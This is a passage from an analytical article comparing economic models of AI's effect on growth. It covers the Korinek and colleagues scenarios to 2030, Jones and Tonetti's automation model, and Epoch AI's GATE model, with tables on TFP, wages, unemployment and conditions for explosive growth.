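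Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate most of the evidence on how companies use AI. The rule also describes a one-off gain. It leaves out the extra machines that people buy when output rises and any effect of AI on the pace of research.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues add investment, research and unemployment to this calculation in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI company Anthropic. They divide US workers into the 62% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In their model, AI affects only the cognitive group.

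All scenarios start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of work and people used it for 10% of that work. The 14% comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models in their jobs. The 10% is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. AI was therefore doing or assisting with about 1.4% of all work. The scenarios differ in how quickly this share grows and how much AI improves the work. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

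| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain in that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
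| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The gains could be larger than in the extreme scenario. Its assumed productivity gain of 123% is well above what most field trials have found, but an estimate from conversations with Claude implies a gain of almost 400%. Using that figure with the scenario's other assumptions would raise the TFP gain from 13% to about 23%.

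GDP rises much more than TFP because automated work needs machines, and a higher return on capital leads people to supply them. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. This assumes that the supply of capital rises by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price. The next table shows how the extreme scenario changes with this elasticity of capital supply.

| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
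|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9% |
| 3 | +32% | +10% |
| 6 | +37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% |

The same AI can therefore lower or raise the average wage, depending on how quickly the economy builds machines. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors finance worldwide and companies build in a year or two. Shortages of power and grid connections make that optimistic, so the first row deserves more attention than a sensitivity test usually gets.

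Cognitive workers bear most of the losses in the extreme scenario. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% from its mid-2026 level, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. The split between lower wages and lost jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. If they adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off.

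Growth of 15% could not last in this model, because AI affects only cognitive work. If AI eventually did all of that work at no cost, displaced workers moved to other jobs and capital kept pace, output would be about seven times as high as without AI, given the model's elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. At the 2030 growth rate, the economy would reach that level about 12 years after 2030, and growth would then slow. Capable robots would raise this limit, but Korinek and colleagues leave them out, which is the main reason they end their simulation in 2030.

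Research contributes very little. A larger economy spends more on research, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. The stock's growth rate rises from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, a difference that takes decades to accumulate. New ideas also don't improve AI in the model, because the scenarios fix AI's abilities in advance. The small effect is therefore not evidence against an acceleration driven by automated research. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound.

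They also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI, then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 who answered all five questions. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time at all on a task suited to it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time. The survey is useful for translating public opinion into economic terms, but it is not evidence about which scenario will happen.

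### Dividing past growth between people and machines

Jones and Tonetti fit their model to a much longer record, the accounts of US private business from 1950 to 2023, along with data on agriculture and four narrower industries. They use these data to estimate how much faster machines improved at their tasks than people did at theirs. No statistical agency measures this difference, so they derive it in two steps.

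Jones and Tonetti begin with the efficiency of labour in private business, which grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributed to that growth because workers with fewer tasks left can do more of each. As in the earlier task model, automating a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year adds x/(1−σ) to annual growth, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, automation contributes 2.4 percentage points. The remainder, which they call baseline growth, is about −0.1%. It combines people's improvement at their own tasks with all other technical progress.

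TFP growth then equals baseline growth plus capital's share of income times the amount by which machines improve faster than people:

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × machine advantage

Before rounding, the machine advantage comes to 3.6 percentage points a year.

A baseline near zero is consistent with 70 years of rising education because the official accounts have already removed the effect of schooling. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate without a computer is not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950. Baseline growth could also be low because resources became less well allocated.

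The machine advantage is a lower bound if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex calculation, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The paradox fits calculators and chess programs, but it less obviously fits factory machines, which often took over simple movements that people already did quickly.

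The other results cover agriculture since 1950 and the remaining industries from 1987 to 2017. The table gives annual growth rates and the machine advantage in percentage points.

| Sector | TFP growth | Remaining tasks automated | Machine advantage | TFP growth lost without further automation | Machine advantage if automation was half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% | 0.1 |
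| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% | 0.7 |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% | 1.4 |
| Retail | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% | −1.0 |

The machine advantage is at least 3 points in every sector. The fifth column repeats the earlier calculation for the other sectors, assuming that firms stop automating new tasks after the first year of data. Private business loses the most, partly because its data start 37 years earlier than those of the narrower industries, so its losses accumulate for longer.

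### Why the automation dates matter so much

The machine advantage depends heavily on the automation rate, as the last column of the table shows. In private business, it almost disappears at half the rate, because automation then accounts for only 1.2 points of the growth in labour efficiency and baseline growth becomes 1.1%. That leaves almost no TFP growth to attribute to better machines. Dividing by capital's share, which is only 0.35, then magnifies any error. An error of 0.1 points in the automation rate changes the machine advantage by about 0.4 points, and the advantage disappears if the true rate was about 0.8% a year.

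Jones and Tonetti got those rates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both at the start of the period and today. They then asked what fraction of each task machines did at roughly ten-year intervals and averaged the answers. They told the tool to use empirical sources and ignore economic models. They call the result a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error.

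Repetition would show whether the tool gives consistent answers, but not whether they are right. A list of tasks that still exist also leaves out work that disappeared. Historians could check a sample of the dates against records of when firms bought particular machines. Until someone does, the claim that machines improved faster than people is plausible, but the figure of 3.6 points is not well established.

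The choice of σ matters less, but a value of 0.5 produces an implausible result. The machine advantage is 2.2 points when σ is 0.1 and 6.2 points when it is 0.5. At 0.5, private business would have lost 134% of its TFP growth without further automation, so productivity would have fallen. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their scenarios. If that value is right, ChatGPT probably overstated how quickly machines took over tasks.

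### From past automation to future growth

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy spends a constant share of its output on research. New ideas make machines better at every task. They also make people better, but much more slowly. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks. Output grows, and so does spending on research. Since research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, automating production also automates research.

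The model's two simulations start in 2020 and assume a return to research of one third, population growth of 1% and a saving rate of 20%. The first is fitted to data on private business, so a 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4.1% better and people 0.5% better. The second assumes that machines in every industry have the advantage they have in the computer industry, so the same increase in ideas makes machines 10% better.

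| | Continuation of past patterns | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Later income | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite around 2060 |

In the first projection, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that reaches full automation with one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. Growth is nearly identical in the two until after the end of the century. In the second projection, the difference matters much sooner, because income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

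The second projection is less extreme than its label suggests. TFP in the computer industry grew by 12.8% a year, of which up to 9 percentage points were baseline growth. The simulation includes the industry's machine advantage but not its baseline growth. It also starts in 2020 with the economy growing at twice the US long-run average, which did not happen. If progress switched to this path in 2026, the date of infinite income would be up to six years later.

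When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, one number determines whether growth eventually explodes:

Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s))

Here r is the return to research, and θ_K and θ_L are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improves machines and people. s is capital's long-run share of income, which Jones and Tonetti put at 36%. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth.

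Φ is 0.95 in the first projection, which continues past patterns, and 2.06 in the second. With population growth (n) at 1% a year, the first projection leads to economic growth of 19% a year in the very long run. This is surprising for the slow scenario, and small changes in the inputs can greatly alter it. If the population grew by 0.25% a year, long-run growth would be under 5%. If n stays at 1% but the return to research is 0.25, close to what Erdil and colleagues estimated from the US record, Φ falls to 0.71 and long-run growth to about 2.5%.

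A slightly higher capital share would raise Φ above 1. This happens when s exceeds about 38%, and capital's share of private business income was already 42% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti's formula for s also gives 41%, not 36%, with the parameter value printed in the paper, although that value may be a misprint in a preliminary draft. At 42%, Φ would be 1.16 and growth would eventually explode. But if growth starts at 2%, the singularity is about 300 years away according to the simple equation for accelerating growth. The forecast of slow growth for the next few decades is therefore much more robust than the forecast that growth will never explode.

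Weak links also delay the explosion in the second projection. Under the simple equation, growth would start at 4.2% and become infinite in about 23 years. In the full simulation this takes about 40 years, because people improve slowly at the remaining tasks, which limits output until machines can do nearly all of them.

### From computing power to output

*GATE* starts from the inputs used to build AI instead of from past automation or current use. It follows the effects of investment through the whole world economy:

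1. People invest in chips and in research that improves chips and software. This increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of algorithms.
2. Computing power used for training determines which tasks AI can do. Between a lower and an upper threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. If the thresholds were a factor of 10 billion apart, for example, each tenfold increase would automate about another 10%.
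3. Computing power used to run AI determines how many digital workers do each automated task.
4. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, some of which pays for the next round of investment.

Computing power for training a model and for running it are partly interchangeable, because a smaller model can do a harder task if it runs for longer. In one of Epoch AI's examples, using 100 times as much computing power to run a model has the same effect as using 10 times as much to train it. Beyond roughly that point, only a larger training run can make the task possible.

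An imaginary planner makes all the decisions, dividing output each year between consumption, chips, other capital, hardware research and software research, and computing power between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximise people's wellbeing over time, discounting future wellbeing by 5% a year. Because the planner knows exactly how AI will develop, investment can surge years before most of the benefits arrive.

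Real investors are less certain than the model's planner that full automation is possible, and a company captures only part of the benefit of its research. Epoch AI acknowledges that the assumption about research could substantially exaggerate the pace of growth. Users can therefore make the planner less certain about full automation or make it undervalue research. By default, workers whose tasks are automated move freely to new ones, but users can instead assume that these workers never find another task.

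### What GATE's default settings imply

Epoch AI designed GATE as an interactive tool for comparing assumptions, and its charts illustrate possible outcomes rather than one central forecast. The default settings, which include an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61 and a labour share of income of 65%, imply a limit to the gain from partial automation. The table shows how much output could rise if the supply of digital workers for the automated tasks were unlimited and people moved to the other tasks.

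| Share of labour tasks automated | Maximum output, capital fixed | Maximum output, capital keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 345 times |

Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last tasks, so the amount of computing power needed for full automation is probably the most important setting in the model. It is also one of the least certain. Epoch AI lists the training needed for automation first among the inputs with little evidence.

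In GATE, growth accelerates for a while after full automation. With the default settings, 1% more spending on research eventually raises hardware efficiency by about 1.8% and software efficiency by about 0.4%. Doubling all investment therefore raises effective compute almost tenfold, which is more than enough for increasing returns. But GATE assumes that hardware can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software at most 10,000 times. When technology reaches those limits, growth can come only from building more machines, and it levels off. The model therefore cannot produce a singularity.

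At least one of GATE's defaults is already out of date. The model starts with $200 billion a year of investment in computing. Five US technology companies alone spent more than twice that on capital projects in 2025, although not all of it went to AI.

GATE's largest omission is research outside AI. Investment improves chips and AI software, but AI cannot help to discover a better drug or a cheaper way to build houses. General productivity stays constant, and Epoch AI warns that this could make the results too conservative. GATE also ignores shortages of training data, which could make the results too optimistic. Tasks in the model differ only in how much computing they need, so a physical task such as nursing is a harder version of office work. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model has no wages, prices or competing companies, and there is no way to compare its predictions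 with financial markets.

### Where the disagreements come from

The models answer different questions, so their headline numbers are not directly comparable.

| Model | Fitted to | Years covered | Can faster research keep accelerating growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | AI use in mid-2026 | to 2030 | no |
| Jones and Tonetti | US accounts and automation dates since 1950 | to about 2200 | yes |
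| *GATE* | trends in computing power and algorithms | about 80 years | only through AI hardware and software, up to a limit |

Some of the same economists worked on papers whose forecasts conflict. Charles Jones co-wrote two of these papers, and Anton Korinek also worked on the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years of automating software research. The forecasts therefore differ mostly because of their assumptions, not because they come from rival schools of economics.

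For the next few years, the most important assumption is how much work AI will do and how well. In the simple rule, the extreme scenario's TFP gain is 20 times as large as the modest one's. The extreme scenario assumes that AI can affect 2.5 times as much work, that people use it for three times the share of that work, and that the logarithm of the productivity gain is 2.7 times as large, and the rule multiplies these three factors. Acemoglu's disagreement with Aghion and Bunel was also about the inputs to the calculation.

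The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters little over this period. In the extreme scenario, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the TFP gain only from about 13% to 12%, ignoring the small effect of new ideas. Weak links limit output mainly when AI has made some tasks almost free, and a gain of 123% is far too small to do that. The elasticity matters much more over several decades.

The speed of automation is another way to compare the papers. Jones and Tonetti measure the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and Korinek and colleagues' assumptions imply similar figures for AI.

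| Case | Remaining human tasks automated per year |
|---|---|
| Modest scenario, 2026–2030 | 0.4% |
| US private business, 1950–2023 | 1.7% |
| Substantial scenario, 2026–2030 | 2.4% |
| US computer industry, 1987–2017 | 4.2% |
| Extreme scenario, 2026–2030 | 8.6% |

The comparison is rough because the scenarios count only automation by AI, on top of 2% ordinary growth, and weight tasks by wages, but the assumptions are clearly far apart. In the extreme scenario, the whole economy automates work about twice as fast as the computer industry did. On this measure, Jones and Tonetti's faster projection is not an upper limit, although they describe their two projections as extremes, with reality probably somewhere in between.

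Conversable Economist interprets Jones's work to mean that AI will have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. This fairly summarizes the projection based on past patterns, but weak links alone do not imply a modest effect. The extreme scenario also has an elasticity below 1, yet its growth reaches 15% within four years because AI spreads quickly through cognitive work.

Over longer periods, research matters more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation and more research. Korinek and colleagues leave out this feedback loop, while GATE restricts it to AI hardware and software. The models' predictions about whether growth can keep accelerating therefore depend mostly on assumptions that four years of data could barely test.

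### Comparison with recent productivity data

US productivity figures do not yet favour one scenario over another. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicator of productivity growth was still neutral in July 2026, and Jones and Tonetti's accounts end in 2023, before AI could have had much effect.

All three scenarios would predict a neutral reading at this stage. The table shows the TFP growth that Korinek and colleagues' model produces when run year by year on their assumptions. Without AI, TFP growth would be 1%.

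| Year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 2027 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 2028 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 2029 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |

In 2026, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only 0.4 percentage points, which a mild slowdown or an ordinary data revision could hide. Korinek and colleagues make the same point about jobs. The small effects so far could mean that AI's influence will stay small, or that a much larger change has just begun.

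The data are a better test of Jones and Tonetti's faster projection. An economy on that path since 2020 would by now be growing by more than 5% a year, and its productivity growth would not look neutral. The absence of these signs counts against the idea that machines throughout the economy have already been improving as fast as those in the computer industry, but not against the idea that they could start to do so later.

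Some benefits of AI, even large ones, would hardly appear in these figures. Conversable Economist highlights Jones's suggestion that AI-assisted research could give people decades of additional healthy life, which could be worth more to them than faster growth. GDP counts what people spend on a treatment but not the value of the years it adds.

The extreme scenario should be visible in the productivity data by the end of 2027, since it implies TFP growth more than twice the usual rate. The substantial scenario would be harder to recognise because its TFP growth is only 0.3 percentage points above the modest scenario's in 2027 and 0.7 above in 2028. It could take until 2029 or later to tell those two apart.
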